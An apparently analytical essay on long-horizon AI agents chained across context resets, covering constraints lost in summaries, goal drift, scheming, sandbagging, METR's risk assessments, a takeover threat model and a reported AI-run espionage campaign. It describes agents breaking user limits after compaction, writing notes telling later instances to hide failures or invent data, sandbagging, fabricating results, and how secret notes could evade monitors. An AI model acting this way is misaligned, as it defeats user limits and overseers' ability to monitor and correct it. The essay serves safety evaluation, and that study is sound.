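The model's general tendencies also persist, because every episode runs on the same weights. A model that refuses to publish people's salaries in one episode will probably refuse in the next. But the weights don't change during the project, so they can't hold anything specific to it.

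An agent can often recover lost facts by looking at the files or running the program. It is much harder to recover a limit on how to do the work. Suppose the payroll manager tells the agent on the first day not to change anything in the live database without approval. The agent follows this instruction during the first episode. When its context fills up, the summary lists the thirty-four finished files, the oddity about the dates and the next step, which is to make the remaining files work with real data. It leaves out the manager's limit. Two episodes later, a test fails because some dates in the live database are malformed, and the agent corrects them there without approval. All sixty files now pass their tests. The agent could not have recovered the limit from the disk, because no code or test depended on it.

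### Limits that drop out of summaries

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, ran a similar experiment with an email inbox. The user asked an agent based on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails to delete, and added, "don't act until I tell you to." Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the model replaced it with a summary. A scripted message then told the agent to continue, without approving any deletions. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before the summary, but it did in 30 afterwards. It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the user's instruction not to act, and in 28 of the 75 where the summary left it out.

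When the user repeated the limit right after the summary, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. A summary can also change the task, which may be why the number didn't fall further. In one session, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. Each task had a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and a later request that would break it. No model broke a rule that was still in its context. After the context had been summarized once, the models broke the rules 30% of the time. An AI judge checked the summaries for five of the models to see whether the rule had survived. Those models broke the rule 0% of the time when it had survived and 38% of the time when it hadn't. Models that had never received the rules broke them 47% of the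 time.

The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. In a smaller test, GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries, but in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. The type of rule also mattered. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for arbitrary company rules, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for norms that models learn in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Company rules are easier to lose between episodes because, unlike those norms, they aren't stored in the model's weights.

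It is less clear how often limits disappear in ordinary work. Wang and colleagues inserted 15 limits into long conversations and found that summaries kept only 17% of them on average. That figure is probably too low for the best current systems, because most of the summarising models were small, and in two of the three settings the researchers had joined unrelated conversations, which makes a lone instruction look irrelevant. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied 44 real coding sessions in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* and found that summaries kept 81% of 269 user instructions. Summaries left out 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone, like the payroll manager's limit.

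Losses build up because the model writes each summary from the one before. In a benchmark where agents rebuild an existing program, Salle and colleagues tracked three rules against copying the original, using the internet and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary lacked 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. If every summary lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first did, the tenth would lack 2.92. The loss probably slows down because the average combines very different models. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.73 rules on average, while those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.51.

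The agents' scores showed little sign of this. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well however often they summarised, since they could recover the goal and their progress from the files. Losing rules in summaries also doesn't explain why agents started cheating in these runs, because the cheating began before the first summary.

### Keeping a limit in force

Asking the model to keep the user's constraints when it summarizes isn't enough, since the prompt that Salle and colleagues used already did that. Keeping constraints outside the summary works better. In Chen's tests, violations rose by 50 points when the user had given a rule during the conversation, but didn't rise when the same rule was in the system message, a fixed instruction that the scaffold keeps at the start of the context. Copying the rules back into the context after every summary took about 47 tokens and reduced violations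 to zero. Wang and colleagues used a separate model call to pick out constraints and attach them to each summary, which preserved more than 90% of them.

A scaffold can also enforce a limit without relying on the agent to read it. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a ten-day research project with the help of worker agents. One worker stopped while the job it was watching was still running, which could leave expensive computers idle. The system added a rule against this to every worker's instructions. After a worker stopped early again, a new guard in the scaffold prevented workers from doing so, and the problem didn't return. The payroll company could similarly give the agent a password that lets it read the live database but not change it.

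Summaries can also add rules and permissions that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested this in two small open models. Depending on the model, 1.2% or 2.4% of summaries contained an invented restriction, and 0.1% or 1.3% contained a false permission. In one case, someone approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval, but the summary left out the withdrawal and listed the approval as valid once a maintenance window opened. The next instance renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the instance didn't rename the folder in any run.

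Across two sets of such cases, removing the false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu combined these sets after seeing the results, and the effect was weaker in a later set (17 to 11 in 48 runs). Invented restrictions were easier to prevent by changing the original instructions, which contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with one saying that approval was needed only where the rules or the user's request required it, the share of summaries with an invented restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on new tasks. Agents still asked for approvals that the task did require in almost the same number of runs.

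### Plans as commitments

An agent may know every fact and limit and still abandon the plan. Suppose the agent in the first payroll episode decides to convert all the files before switching databases, and the accountants schedule their work around that. A later agent might reconsider and decide to switch one department at a time. Either plan could work, but changing plans halfway through could leave the accountants with two incomplete systems.

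In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that people need plans because they don't have time to work out the best action every time they act. An intention settles a question in advance. Plans are usually partial, so someone may decide to change databases in April and leave the details for later. That person then has to settle further questions, such as who will train the staff, and rule out options that conflict with the plan. The plan also lets other people, and the person's later self, rely on what will happen.

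This only works if plans are fairly stable. On Bratman's account, a sensible planner doesn't reopen a settled question without a good reason, but reconsiders if circumstances change enough. A later self therefore needs to know what the earlier self decided, treat that decision as settled by default, and understand its purpose well enough to fill in the details and recognise when the decision no longer makes sense.

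A scaffold can do much to keep an agent on the same goal and plan. In the system Nijkamp and colleagues describe, the agent read a file of "standing decisions" every time it woke up, which recorded the answers its human supervisor had given. Each experiment had a card that set out in advance what would count as success and when to stop, so later sessions could apply the rule instead of deciding again after seeing the results. A reviewer with no memory of the conversation checked plans before the agent used computing time on them. Over ten days the agent woke 211 times and its context was reset 47 times, while a person attended to it once a day. It reproduced a published result on training AI models, and the team reports that it kept track of the project through every reset. The evidence comes from a single project described by the people who built the system, with no comparison run without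 the files.

Bratman's account fits successive episodes less well in one respect. A person's intention normally persists without being written down, along with some memory of the reasons for it. A new episode finds the plan as one text among others and must decide how much authority to give it. An episode that gives the plan too little authority will start planning again, while one that gives it too much may act on a false approval like the one in Chu's experiment, which a person who remembered the withdrawal would have ignored.

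A chain of episodes may be closer to a group of people with a shared plan, which Bratman analysed in later work. He argued that people who act together don't need identical plans, but their parts must fit together. Similarly, a payroll episode can choose its own way to convert a file as long as the result works with what earlier episodes built.

### Drift while the goal is still in view

An agent can also depart from its goal while the goal is still in its context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this *goal drift* in a simulated investment fund. The agent had fixed instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock served only one of these goals. It then received news stories and emails from staff and investors that favoured the other goal but contained no direct order to change. The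 drift score measured how far the share of the budget invested in stocks that served the assigned goal fell below the share in a run without such pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a score of 0.2.

All four models, which dated from 2024, drifted. When the goal was profit and the instructions simply stated it, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the goal was to minimise emissions, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. Telling the agent to completely ignore the other goal almost eliminated the drift.

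Returning to a goal after a detour was harder. In another version, the agent first had to make money for a while and then go back to minimising emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a detour of just 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted even after 64 steps, which took more than 90,000 tokens. Agents failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought new ones that conflicted with the goal.

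The distance between the instructions and the decision doesn't seem to be the main cause of drift, because the models mostly drifted much less when Arike and colleagues replaced the detour with an equally long stretch of one repeated token. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of earlier behaviour in the context, although most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

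Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Under pressure to abandon the goal of profit, all the newer models kept to it for 30 steps with only minor fluctuations, while the older GPT-4o mini drifted. They then had each newer model take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, with its full record in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered.

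After GPT-4o mini had strayed from the goal for 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to it within ten steps. Most of the other models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. The payroll project could have a similar problem if an earlier episode had written code that changes the live database. A later agent might follow the manager's limit in its own code but leave the inherited code in place.

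Models can also persist in a pattern set by their own earlier actions. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the fixed instruction from maximising profit to minimising emissions after 15 steps, without announcing the change. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning turned on usually switched.

These experiments gave the new agent the entire record, whereas a fresh episode typically gets only a summary and files. A reset might prevent some inherited drift by removing the examples of bad behaviour, but it can also remove limits, as the inbox experiment showed. A scaffold that restates the original goal and limits after a reset would avoid both problems, as long as the files don't contain the same bad pattern.

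### Whether failures on long tasks are random or systematic

Drift pushes an agent in a particular direction, but many failures on long tasks are more random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers from Anthropic and other institutions, measured how much of a model's error falls into each kind. They ran models at least 30 times on each question or task and split the error into two parts:

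$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, while much of the error is variance if its answers are scattered. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *incoherence*. A model can therefore become more incoherent while making fewer mistakes, if its systematic mistakes fall faster than its random ones.

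The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. This is partly because models reason longer about harder questions, but the pattern remained when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate. In the Qwen3 family, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but no more coherent, and perhaps less, on the hardest ones.

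Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is somewhat reassuring about single long runs, but less so about chains, which often include checks and repeated attempts that remove random errors. In the study, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged.

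Suppose a model has an error of 0.10, made up of 0.08 variance and 0.02 squared bias. Averaging eight attempts reduces the variance to 0.01 and the total error to 0.03, but raises the systematic share of the error from 20% to 67%. A scaffold that filters out random mistakes may therefore leave a chain with mostly systematic ones. Averaging also works only when the agent can try again, which rules out irreversible actions such as deleting a database.

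The study was also unlikely to find models that had learned to pursue a wrong goal through faulty training. The researchers believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect it to become the main source of error as models become more capable, because other errors would shrink.

### Goals from outside and goals of the model's own

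A chain of episodes can pursue a long project even if the model has no long-term goals. Each payroll agent reads that the company wants all sixty files converted, does its share and stops. It doesn't need to care what happens after its episode ends, just as a temporary worker can help build a bridge without caring whether anyone finishes it. The goal lasts because each agent gets it from the company or from a shared file, so anyone who edits that file can change the goal.

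A *beyond-episode goal* is different because the model itself aims at something that happens after its current episode. Joe Carlsmith analysed such goals in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether an AI might behave well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith uses "episode" for the period whose results training rewards or punishes, which may be longer than a single context. A model with a goal beyond that period might have reason to protect the goal from further training, and could do so by appearing to behave as its developers want.

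Carlsmith describes two main ways such a goal could arise. It could develop before the model reasons about gaming its training, because goals don't automatically come with time limits. A model that learns to value working software might also value software that works next year. Training wouldn't necessarily correct this, since it penalises a long-term goal only when pursuing it lowers the score within the training period. Training could also create the goal because having it raises scores. A model with a long-term goal may try hard to score well now so that training doesn't change the goal, and training strengthens whatever produces high scores.

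There are also reasons to expect that a model won't have such a goal. Training penalises a model whenever it gives up reward now for something later, and developers can set up tests that offer this trade. A model could do well by caring only about the present task, or by following learned habits without a single overall goal. Carlsmith put the chance of this kind of scheming at about 25% if developers used the methods of the time to train goal-directed AIs that understood their own situation.

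Training on long tasks complicates the distinction between within-episode and beyond-episode goals. When Luo and colleagues trained models to keep notes, the reward depended on a result that came after one or more context resets. This in effect trains a model to pursue results that come after its current context ends. By Carlsmith's definition, such a goal needn't be beyond-episode, because the whole task falls within one training episode.

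The same point matters when interpreting messages that models write to later instances. System cards have reported such messages since at least 2025, when Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 described hidden notes by an early version of the model. More recently, OpenAI published notices about summaries that models wrote during reinforcement learning. According to Chu, models used some of these summaries to tell the next instance to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and says better grading reduced the rate in later training.

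These instructions are dangerous whatever their cause, because a later instance may follow them. But they aren't strong evidence of a long-term goal. If the reward depends on how good the final result looks, an instruction to hide a failure could raise the score for the task in progress. It would be more worrying if models left messages that served the same purpose across unrelated tasks and gained nothing from them in the current task.

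Long runs can also expose problems that shorter tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a model trained for long-running tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't caught. OpenAI then built new tests and added monitoring of whole runs, which could reveal a gradual change of purpose even when each action looks harmless on its own.

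### Whether copies would coordinate without communicating

If a model had a long-term goal of its own, its copies might be able to work towards it together without exchanging messages. Each could predict what it would do in another copy's position and expect that copy to do it. People can sometimes coordinate this way too, as when two friends who lose each other at a fair both go to the main gate.

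Copies often make the same choices, like the agents in Anthropic's game experiment that picked the same branch name. This could help a later instance guess where an earlier one had left a file. But many projects need copies to do different things. If ten agents each choose one of ten groups of payroll files at random, they have only a 0.04% chance of covering all ten. A shared preference for the first group would make this even less likely. The agents need something to distinguish them, such as a number for each agent or a list of groups already taken.

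Copies also don't always agree on what matters. When Hägele and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected repeatedly, it responded differently in nearly every sample. Copies that vary this much would be poorly suited to a plan that needs them all to give the same answer. Newer models may be more consistent, and having copies read the same goal file could also help.

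The kind of goal also matters. If all the copies want a particular company to succeed, they want the same outcome, but if each wants to keep itself running, they want different outcomes and may compete for the same computers. Even copies that share a goal need to know what has already been done. If one copy finishes the first stage of a project and leaves no trace of it, the others can't know that it is time for the second.

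## Whether a short horizon rules out a catastrophic project

Some arguments that current AI is safe rely on its short time horizon. In its simplest form, the argument has three premises:

1. A catastrophic project, such as escaping human control, takes long and sustained work.
2. The model's time horizon is far shorter than that.
3. A model can't complete a project much longer than its horizon.

If all three premises are true, the model can't carry out the project. Researchers can support the second with measurements. The third often goes unstated, and chains of episodes are the main reason to doubt it.

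### METR's argument about GPT-5

The clearest example is METR's August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR concluded that slightly improved versions of GPT-5 were very unlikely to become dangerous through *AI R&D automation* or *rogue replication*. In AI R&D automation, AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or otherwise sets off very rapid progress. In rogue replication, AI systems acquire and keep the resources they need to run without people, and avoid being shut down. METR thinks an AI takeover is unlikely unless one of these happens first, though it accepts that there may be other routes.

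In November 2025 METR applied the same approach to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes. It first projected the horizon of OpenAI's models six months ahead. To be cautious, it assumed OpenAI might have had an equally capable model two months before the release, and took a value near the top of the range of forecasts. This gave a horizon of 13 hours and 25 minutes by April 2026. METR thought most other reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours.

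It then compared a 20-hour horizon with what the two dangers would require. Agents at that level would still fail more than half the time on longer tasks, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it. Their 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so they would fail more than a fifth of day-long tasks. A tenfold speedup of research would need almost full automation, because a researcher who spends more than 10% of the original time checking and correcting the AI's code can't become ten times as fast. For rogue replication, agents would have to carry out far more complex operations reliably while police and fraud investigators tried to stop them.

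METR also assumed that agents do worse in the real world than on its tests. Agents that solved hour-long programming problems had made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that an agent's code for real software projects often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review.

METR also relied on OpenAI's assurances that training had not taught the model to hide its abilities and that the company had shared any tools known to improve performance drastically. It did not verify these statements, and it set aside the possibility of a major breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power.

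METR therefore used the horizon as a rough guide to an agent's general ability, not as a limit on how long a project can be. It also tried some chaining. With OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, the model had a horizon of less than an hour, and a simple scaffold that summarised old context also seemed to do worse than METR's usual one. These comparisons used slightly different sets of tasks, and the tasks were too short to show what many agents could do on a project lasting months.

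### How METR argues now

Agents have since passed the 20-hour limit. Faisal reports a work week for recent models, which is twice as long. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's capabilities with the tasks it had.

METR now considers more than capabilities when assessing risk. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes studying whether a company's agents would attempt serious harm, whether they could get away with it, and how much they speed up AI research. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a broader assessment that METR tried in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The evidence included eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure.

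Limited capabilities still provide much of the reassurance. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert* capabilities. This is narrower than a claim about time horizons, since an agent that can complete a long project openly might fail to do so in secret.

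Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

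Two weeks later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had much more access for this review, though outsiders can check little of its reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The review accompanied METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Newsroom America, that assessment found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

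A doubling is far below the tenfold speedup in METR's 2025 argument, but it may still matter. In a review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. An agent can contribute to a dangerous project without completing it alone, so a safety argument has to cover chains in which people do some of the work.

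### Does a limit on episodes limit the project?

A defender of the short-horizon argument can accept that chaining works in theory and still treat the horizon as a practical limit. Writing notes, dividing work and checking results are difficult tasks, and a model that can't stay on course for a day will probably do them badly. The same weakness would then limit both its single episodes and the chain. Outside checks help only partly, because copies of a model share blind spots. Luna's trouble running a profitable shop fits this view.

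Some people take the opposite view and think the horizon is no limit at all, because a good enough scaffold lets any competent worker carry out longer projects. People also forget things, sleep and change jobs, yet companies use records, managers and replacements to finish projects that last decades. With AI, a company can start a thousand replacement agents in an afternoon. On this view, an AI with a reliable one-month horizon would be no more limited by the length of a project than people are.

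METR's 2025 tests give this view some support. METR calculated the horizon of an imaginary agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. It came to about 10 hours, almost four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with no improvement in any model. METR warns that this is too high, because the calculation uses the luckiest agent on each task, chosen after the fact, and may count some cheating as success. A real scaffold would also need a good verifier to recognise the best attempt without METR's scores.

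The record of chained systems is hard to reconcile with either view. Greenblatt's agents did months of useful software work, which they shouldn't have been able to do if the horizon were a general limit. But the same setup made only about a week of progress on AI research, which is too little if scaffolds can remove the limit from any project. A better explanation is that the horizon limits only projects that are hard to split or check. That fits the compiler, the proof and the weak results on research judgment.

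We can't tell in advance from this middle view which projects are hard to split. People may think a project needs one continuous mind until someone, possibly an AI, finds a good way to divide it. But on this view, the length of a catastrophic project matters less to a safety argument than whether its parts are separable and whether an agent can tell when it has done each part properly.

### What kind of project a catastrophe would be

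Chains work best when each piece gives quick, clear feedback. An agent finds out at once whether it has logged in to a computer, but it may wait months for an ambiguous answer when it tries to win over a government official. It also can't rehearse the takeover of a country and fix its mistakes before the real attempt.

A project's chance of success also depends on whether a single failure ends it. Suppose an attacker has a 15% chance of breaking into each of 30 independent targets and needs only one. The chance of at least one success is 99%. Now suppose another project has 30 necessary steps, each with a 15% chance of exposing the project and ending it. The chance of completing all 30 is less than 1%. The agent could be equally reliable in both projects, but only the first lets it continue after a failure.

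Opponents who adapt make even finished work unreliable. The payroll agent can build on file thirty-four because nobody is trying to break it. In a hostile project, defenders can change a stolen password or close an account weeks after the agent obtained it, undoing a step that had passed every check. Running many instances in parallel gives defenders less time to respond, but it also creates more activity for them to notice.

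If a project must stay secret, even a small chance of prompting an investigation in each episode adds up over a long chain, just as unchecked errors do. Checking can't remove this risk, because a verifier can reject bad code but can't undo what an investigator has learned. Secrecy also makes it harder to use shared task lists, large test runs and advice from people, which help other chains.

Keeping notes makes a project harder to keep secret, because anyone who finds them can learn as much about the plan as the model does in its next episode. A model's written reasoning can also reveal the plan. METR tested whether an automated monitor could tell when models used clues to answer questions they couldn't otherwise have answered. It reports that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for the monitor to notice. This suggests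 that complicated plans are harder to hide than simple ones, at least for models from 2025 that still reasoned legibly. But monitoring helps only if someone can read the text. If an agent rents its own server and keeps its notes there, its developer may never see them.

Many harmful projects depend on judgment about which target matters, how opponents will react and when to act. AI agents have been weakest at this kind of work. A person can supply the judgment, though, so this weakness protects better against an AI acting alone than against a criminal who uses one.

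These features vary greatly between the projects that worry safety researchers.

| Project | What favours a chain | What works against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up AI research inside a company | Much of the work has tests or scores, and the company provides computers and has no reason to hide the work from itself | Some experiments are very expensive, and choosing them takes judgment |
| Rogue replication | An agent can see whether a copy is running and has money, and many copies can try | Companies and police respond, and payments leave records |
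| Quiet sabotage across many small tasks | Each act fits in one episode and needs no handoff | Reviewers may notice a pattern, and each act may do little harm |
| Seizing control of a country | Some preparations divide well | There is no rehearsal, opponents adapt, and a failure may be final |

A short horizon is most reassuring about the last of these and much less reassuring about AI research, where agents work openly with people who can make the decisions that the agents make badly. Rogue replication falls in between. Agents that earn more than they cost to run could pay for more copies through many short jobs, but they would have to do it while others tried to stop them.

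Quiet sabotage may not need a long plan. Anthropic's risk report has a separate claim about "diffuse sandbagging" (sandbagging is deliberately doing worse than one can). If every copy of a model tends to do slightly worse work on safety research, the effects can add up even if the copies never communicate. The horizon then limits only what each copy does in one task. METR left sabotage of AI companies out of its November 2025 assessment, partly because it was hard to decide what to include. It warned, however, that such sabotage could make a later takeover harder to prevent.

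### The 2025 espionage campaign

A real case shows how far a hostile chain could get when horizons were only a few hours. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025, about a month after METR's GPT-5 report. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

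The group's scaffold split the operation into small technical tasks and gave them to several instances of Claude. It tracked progress on each target and combined the results across sessions. The agents also wrote structured notes on what they had found and done, so the work could resume after an interruption. This kept operations going for several days without a person having to reconstruct what had happened.

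Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and made the most important decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a system to attacking it, and which data to take. Minutes of human judgment were enough to direct hours of work by the agents. In one example, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In another, Claude analysed a database for 2 to 6 hours and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results.

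The Claude agents also made serious errors, often overstating their findings and sometimes inventing data. They claimed to have passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A password is easy to test, but in a project with slower feedback, similar errors could mislead the agents for much longer.

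The case has most of the features that help a chain succeed. The targets were separate, many steps gave quick feedback, and the group could fail at most targets and still get something valuable. It also shows the risk of running for a long time, since the sustained activity eventually led to detection. Anthropic then banned accounts and notified victims over ten days. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic, which could see how the group used Claude but not everything else the group did.

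The campaign wasn't a catastrophe, and people directed it throughout, so it is weak evidence that an AI could run a catastrophic project alone. But it is good evidence against the third premise as a general rule, because a chain of limited agents with a little human help carried out an operation that lasted for days.

### What an evaluation of chains would have to test

An evaluation that covers chains has to test the whole system, including the scaffold. The best scaffold for a day-long programming task may work poorly for a project of several months. Evaluators would need access to the developer's internal tools and enough time to improve them. Otherwise a poor result might come from a bad scaffold that a determined user could replace.

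An evaluation's token budget also has to match the project. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget at the time, and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. A single agent on a short task may soon run out of useful things to do, but a chain on a large project can keep using tokens for new parts of the work, repeated attempts and checks. Evaluators should therefore increase the number of instances along with the budget, and let an organiser divide the work.

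Long runs are difficult to fit into current evaluations. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks during ten business days of access. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. Ten days is enough for much parallel work, but not for a project whose agents must wait weeks for deliveries to arrive or for customers or opponents to respond.

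Evaluators can avoid some waiting by testing the difficult points separately. They could prepare the files of a project supposedly three months old, put a false statement in the notes and see whether the AI notices it in a new episode. They could also have a team of defenders close accounts or change the rules partway through. Such tests would show where a chain tends to fail, but only complete runs would show how the failures combine.

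The test tasks can be harmless as long as they share the relevant features of a catastrophic project. For example, evaluators could test secrecy and adaptation with a simulated company under investigation. They could run the simulation once with no human help and once with ten minutes of advice for every few hours of work, about the proportion in the espionage campaign. They could also let monitors read the agents' notes, because a chain that completes the project but gets caught every time is much less dangerous than one that the monitors miss.

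Even if a chain fails in all ten of ten independent long runs, its true success rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. That is low enough to decide against trusting the system with payroll, but too high to rule out a catastrophic project that needs to succeed only once.

Cotra (2026, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months. Longer evaluations would leave test results further behind the newest models. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the newest models at the end of a two-month test will have horizons almost 50% longer than that of the model evaluators started with.
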